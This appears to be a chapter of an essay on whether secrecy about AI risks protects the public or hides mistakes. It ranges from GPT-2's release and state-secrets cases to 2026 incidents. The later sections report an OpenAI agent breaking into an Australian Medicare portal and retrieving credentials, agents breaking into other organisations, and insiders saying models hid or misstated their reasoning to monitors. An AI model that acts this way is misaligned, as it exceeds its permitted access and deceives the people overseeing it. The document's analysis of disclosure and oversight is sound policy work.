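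OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The largest model may have been harmless, the nine-month delay may have given others time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since convincing fake text is hard to spot. Nobody had arranged a comparison that could tell these explanations apart, so the episode doesn't show whether delaying the release helped. It also doesn't prove that AI companies exaggerate their models' dangers, though people have since cited it as proof.

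The students' copy of GPT-2 is more informative, but it showed only that capable programmers with enough computing power could reproduce the model within months. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the whole population of possible attackers matters, and most people who would like to flood a website with fake reviews couldn't have built GPT-2 at any price they would pay.

### The invented case with and without publication

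The invented case makes it possible to see how much each of these uncertainties matters. Without the model, 10 of the 200 novices succeed each year. With the model and its safeguard, the help gets through in 20 attempts, which succeed 15% of the time, while the other 180 succeed 5% of the time:

20 × 15% + 180 × 5% = 12.

This leaves out, for now, novices who would find the workaround themselves. Suppose the developer publishes the method and a third of the novices use it. The safeguard then blocks 60% of attempts instead of 90%, and 18 succeed (80 × 15% + 120 × 5%). If the developer publishes only the success rates and the blocking rate, the safeguard works as well as before, but the publicity may attract more people. With 10% more attempts, about 13 succeed.

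| What the developer publishes | Attempts | Share blocked | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 90% | 12 |
| The rates, and attempts rise by 10% | 220 | 90% | 13.2 |
| The rates, and attempts rise by 50% | 300 | 90% | 18 |
| The method, and one novice in nine uses it | 200 | 80% | 14 |
| The method, and one novice in three uses it | 200 | 60% | 18 |
| The method, one in three uses it, and attempts rise by 10% | 220 | 60% | 19.8 |

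On these figures, publishing the method does five times as much harm as publishing the rates, with six extra successes compared with 1.2. Attention alone would have to raise attempts by half to do as much harm. This supports the distinction evaluators already make between results and methods, but changing any of the several assumptions behind the comparison can change the answer.

The effect of publication depends partly on how many novices would have found the workaround anyway. If 10% would have, there are 13.8 successes without publication, and publishing the method adds 4.2 instead of six. If a third would have, publication adds nothing. *The Progressive*'s lawyers in effect argued that this share was high, and the government argued that it was low.

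It is also uncertain whether publishing the rates attracts people at all. Al-Zawahiri's message suggests that it can. But a novice who reads that the safeguard blocks nine attempts in ten, and that most people fail even with the model's help, may decide not to try. If attempts fell by 10%, there would be 10.8 successes, and publishing the rates would have made people safer. Anyone it did attract might also be less skilled than the original 200, or might otherwise have tried something worse.

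The table also leaves out defenders, who can use published information too. If the authorities responded to the published rates by preventing one in eleven of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, they would cancel the effect of a 10% rise in attempts. If the method were published and reached a third of the novices, the authorities would have to prevent one in three. A repair to the safeguard could do that, but a general warning probably couldn't.

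Outsiders can't check most of these assumptions. The developer's records show how many people tried to get dangerous help from its model and how many it blocked, but not who succeeded afterwards or who used a rival's model. The developer could check whether attempts rose after each publication. With only 200 attempts a year, it couldn't reliably detect a 10% rise, because the number would change by 20 or more from one year to the next about a third of the time by chance alone. A developer with 20,000 attempts a year could easily detect a 10% rise.

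Real developers may have numbers on that scale. If they published monthly totals, along with the dates of their announcements and any leaks, researchers could begin to measure the attention hazard instead of arguing from a message written in 1999. An attacker would learn very little from the totals. But they would show how often people try to misuse a company's products, and the company might prefer to keep that quiet even if nobody could misuse the figure.

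## Does secrecy hide mistakes and self-interest?

A company that won't say how often people try to misuse its models may be protecting the public, its trade secrets or its reputation, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Old government secrets are easier to judge because once officials release a document, anyone can compare it with the reason they gave for hiding it.

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

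On 6 October 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, and its senior lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge asked to read the report in private, and when the government refused, he ruled for the widows.

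The Supreme Court overturned his ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The Court recognised the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. A judge must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim, but if those circumstances suggest a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, he should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in chambers. The justices never read the report. The widows later settled for $170,000 between them, $55,000 less than the trial judge had awarded.

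The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it online. Investigators had traced the accident to an engine fire and found that the aircraft lacked heat shields that the Air Force's own orders required. The report contained this evidence, which the widows needed to prove negligence, but no description of the secret equipment.

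The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court refused in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To undo a judgment after half a century, the families had to prove that an officer of the court had deliberately deceived the judges. The court thought the sworn statements could be read as true, because officials might have feared that the report would reveal something about the B-29 or its mission, even if it contained nothing about the equipment. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

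The judges in 2005 therefore decided only that nobody had proved fraud, and left open whether the report had deserved protection. In *Reynolds*, the report that officials called dangerous could also have made them lose a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court's rule let them avoid showing it to a judge. The case doesn't show that they invented the danger. Someone who read the report in private could have removed any sensitive lines about the mission and given the widows the part about the heat shields.

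### A memo about public opinion

Nobody can be sure of the Air Force's motive in *Reynolds*, but in another case an official wrote his down. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the US Atomic Energy Commission, injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the commission told staff to withhold and classify as secret any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

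President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate the government's radiation experiments. In its final report of October 1995, the committee quoted the memo and concluded that officials had kept some information secret because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and a public reaction that might endanger their programmes.

This is much stronger evidence of self-interest than *Reynolds*. It is hard to see how a foreign power could have used the news that American doctors had injected patients with plutonium, but the patients and their families could have used it in court. Officials may still have believed they were protecting the country, since an outcry might have slowed research they thought it needed. But by that reasoning, any criticism of a weapons programme threatens national security, and officials would never have to distinguish the country's interests from their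 own.

The memo stayed secret for decades. Without it, historians who found the classified medical papers could have attributed their classification to excessive caution. Officials who hide something for a bad reason rarely record that reason so plainly.

### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

Overclassification means keeping information secret when its release would do no relevant harm. Senator Moynihan's commission on government secrecy concluded in 1997 that the US government did far too much of it. The commission quoted an estimate from Rodney McDaniel, a former senior official on President Reagan's National Security Council, and other insiders have also given estimates.

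| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon (1970) | The government could cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90% | The members' judgement |
| Rodney McDaniel, quoted in 1997 | Only about 10% of classification protects legitimate secrets | His experience in the White House |
| Carol Haave, a senior defence official (2004) | About half of classified information is overclassified | Her answer to a question at a congressional hearing |
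| Thomas Kean, who chaired the inquiry into the attacks of September 2001 (2004) | Three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret | His reading for the inquiry |

All four had seen many secrets, and even the lowest estimate is half. But none of them drew a random sample of documents or applied a published test of what deserved protection, so the figures are informed impressions. The estimates also measure different things. The task force wanted officials to classify less and for a shorter time, while Kean was talking about what he had read on one subject.

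Decisions by people with no stake in a document would be better evidence. An appeals panel created in 1995 reviews agencies' refusals to declassify particular documents. It has released at least some of what the agency withheld in well over half of the documents it has decided on. These documents aren't a random sample either, since people mostly appeal when they expect to find something.

Even a reliable estimate of overclassification would not show how often officials hide mistakes. Officials may lose their jobs for classifying too little but are seldom punished for classifying too much, so a cautious official with nothing to hide will classify documents that don't need to be secret. Such caution could account for most of McDaniel's 90%.

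Secrecy can also protect mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. Chinen (2009) argues in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* that secrecy lets a government shift the consequences of wrong information onto citizens without having to answer for them. He discusses the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Both claims turned out to be false. Even if every official believed them, citizens were asked to support a war on evidence they couldn't check.

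Chinen accepts that governments must sometimes hide their sources. But he points out that protecting a source matters only as much as the intelligence it provides, and that intelligence matters only as much as its part in the decision, which can be small. He thinks citizens should ask hard questions about secrecy when war or civil liberties are at stake, and give the argument for it much less weight if the answers are poor.

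### Do people trust information more when it is secret?

Secret mistakes would do less damage if people were sceptical of claims they couldn't check. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd suspected that people instead treat secrecy as a sign of quality, and tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy, reported in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014).

In the first experiment, participants made recommendations about foreign political candidates using some information labelled secret and some labelled public, and they gave more weight to the secret information. In the second, participants read two real government papers that took different sides on a sale of fighter jets. The researchers randomly chose which paper to label secret, and participants tended to rate that paper as better. In the third, everyone read the same National Security Council document. Those who thought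 it had been secret rated both the document and the decisions officials had based on it more highly than those who thought it had always been public.

Because the label was assigned at random, differences between the papers can't explain the results. Relying on such a label can be reasonable, since governments spend a lot of money collecting secrets. But in the third experiment, the label raised people's opinion of a text they could read and judge for themselves.

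This should worry anyone who plans to inform the public about AI through summaries of secret evidence. People might trust a developer's confidential tests more than the tests deserve, whether the developer says that a model is safe or hints that it is too powerful to show anyone. However, people may trust a technology company less than they trust the National Security Council, and they may react differently when they can't read the document at all. Researchers could find out by giving people the same summary of an AI test and telling only half of them that the evidence behind it is secret.

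### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without all the safeguards it puts on its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

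The Australian government has since published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The table is based on that account and uses Australian time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
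| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, having found it in a review of earlier training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
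| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about it either, which is a failure of monitoring rather than secrecy. But OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a government system at least 29 days before the government did.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information.

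He did not claim that an earlier warning would have been dangerous. Such a claim would have made little sense, because privately telling a system's owner about a flaw is the first step in coordinated disclosure, and each day of delay gives others more time to exploit the flaw. OpenAI gave a reason for delay, and the published evidence is consistent with its staff sincerely trying to get the facts right, but also with their being reluctant to send an embarrassing email.

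Even after the wait, the first message was not accurate. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In a statement on 28 September, it said the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned this between the two dates, but in that case it had checked for a month without establishing one of the facts the agency most needed.

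The public had to wait longer, partly because of the government. The messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. There was a good security reason to stay silent while staff were still repairing the portal, since an announcement might have drawn other attackers to it. Wanting to control the news is a weaker reason, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

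In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breach and for how it handled it. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. The company deserves some credit for reporting it, but the government depended on the company's goodwill to find out. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days. Anthropic said it had found no such breach in Australia, so nobody can check whether it would have done so. Both companies said they would welcome a law that made reporting compulsory.

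### Warnings from employees

The secrets in the Medicare case were about something that had already happened, but some of OpenAI's staff had warned of trouble in advance. On 29 September *The New York Times* reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed.

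OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged a "need to move faster" in improving its security and said the company had slowed some AI development. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters had seen the messages, so its report is better evidence than an anonymous recollection.

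The executives could act on these warnings without telling anyone else, so there was no need to keep the warnings from them. They cited the release schedule, a commercial reason, for going ahead. There was a better case for not telling the public exactly where the monitoring was weak, because a thief or a spy could have used those details. But a general statement that OpenAI's own staff considered its monitoring of internal tests inadequate would have helped the public judge the company, and it would have been much less useful to an attacker than the details.

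In early November Reuters reported that security concerns at OpenAI went back years, in a story NDTV republished as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns about security with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, invests heavily in its defences, and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

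Here there was a strong hazard reason not to tell the public, since announcing that a company is easy to steal from invites theft. But the board had the information. If it responded too slowly, as these employees thought, telling more people with the same priorities would not have helped, but telling an outside body with the power to demand fixes might have.

The largest group of insiders spoke to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems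 could be fixed. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The article is good evidence that the worry is common among the people Axios spoke to. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the sources are anonymous and the article doesn't include the test results they described. It also doesn't show that the companies hid the general danger. Anthropic's head of alignment research had written publicly in September that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

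The public lacks the detail it needs to judge how bad the problem is. A company could, for example, publish how often a model misled its monitors without helping anyone misuse the model. Commercial reasons for keeping quiet are easier to find than safety reasons. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that their price fell below the original offer price on the morning the article appeared. The fall may have had other causes, but a company with shareholders has an obvious reason to avoid such headlines.

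The safety tests that companies publish may not fill the gap. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, suggested in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that these tests may not represent how companies use models internally. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged switching off some safeguards during tests in which their models broke into other organisations. This is another reason for companies to publish results with and without safeguards.

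### What the law protects

After the Axios article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. The law gives the employees some protection if they speak to the authorities but little if they speak to the public.

California's transparency law bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to silence them. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If she sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to how the company treated her, the company must prove that it would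 have treated her the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously and keep anyone who uses it informed.

The protection has several gaps:

- **Who.** It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on other laws.
- **What.** A danger counts only if it meets the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach comes nowhere near that.
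- **To whom.** It doesn't cover talking to a journalist, so it would not have protected Axios's sources.
- **What happens next.** As with companies' own incident reports, the public will see only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. California protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but reckless conduct is often legal. The federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, an employee who thinks it has misled investors about safety may be able to use the act. The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press either, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper.

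A developer can't use trade secrecy to stop all such reports. Under a 2016 federal law, an employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The rules for classified information are stricter. An official who thinks the government has suppressed a classified finding about an AI model can take it to an inspector general or, by a prescribed route, to the intelligence committees in Congress, but may go to prison for giving it to a newspaper.

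The European Union goes further. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or obvious, or if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. These conditions suit hazardous information, because someone who can fix the problem usually hears about it before the public does. But it is unclear whether the directive would help an employee in San Francisco, and it doesn't override the rules on classified information.

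Many insiders therefore still have to choose between making a protected report that the public may never see and leaking without protection. Sagar observed of leaks in general that readers cannot judge an anonymous source's motives.

### The secrets that nobody exposed

All these cases reached the public because someone found a document, called a witness or talked to a reporter, so they are a poor guide to how often secrecy hides mistakes. Suppose journalists expose ten cover-ups in a field with 10,000 secrets. If those ten are half of all the cover-ups, then 20 of the secrets, or 0.2%, were cover-ups. If they are only one in a hundred, then 1,000 were, or 10%.

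The exposed cases also leave out secrets that served their purpose, as Berlinski's criticism of Moynihan implies. Similarly, reporters looked for ignored warnings at OpenAI after its agents had broken into other organisations. Staff at other companies may have sent equally worried emails that executives acted on, or ignored without anything going wrong.

Counting disclosures can make the more open company look worse, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Australian breaches by going back through its records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

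A random sample would give a much better answer. One of the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could draw 100 redactions at random, count those that did not protect the public from a real hazard, and publish the count without revealing their contents. If the count were 12, the true share of unjustified redactions would probably lie between 7% and 20%. The sample would miss anything the developer had left out of its documents. Before August, for example, it would have missed the visit by OpenAI's agent to the Medicare portal.
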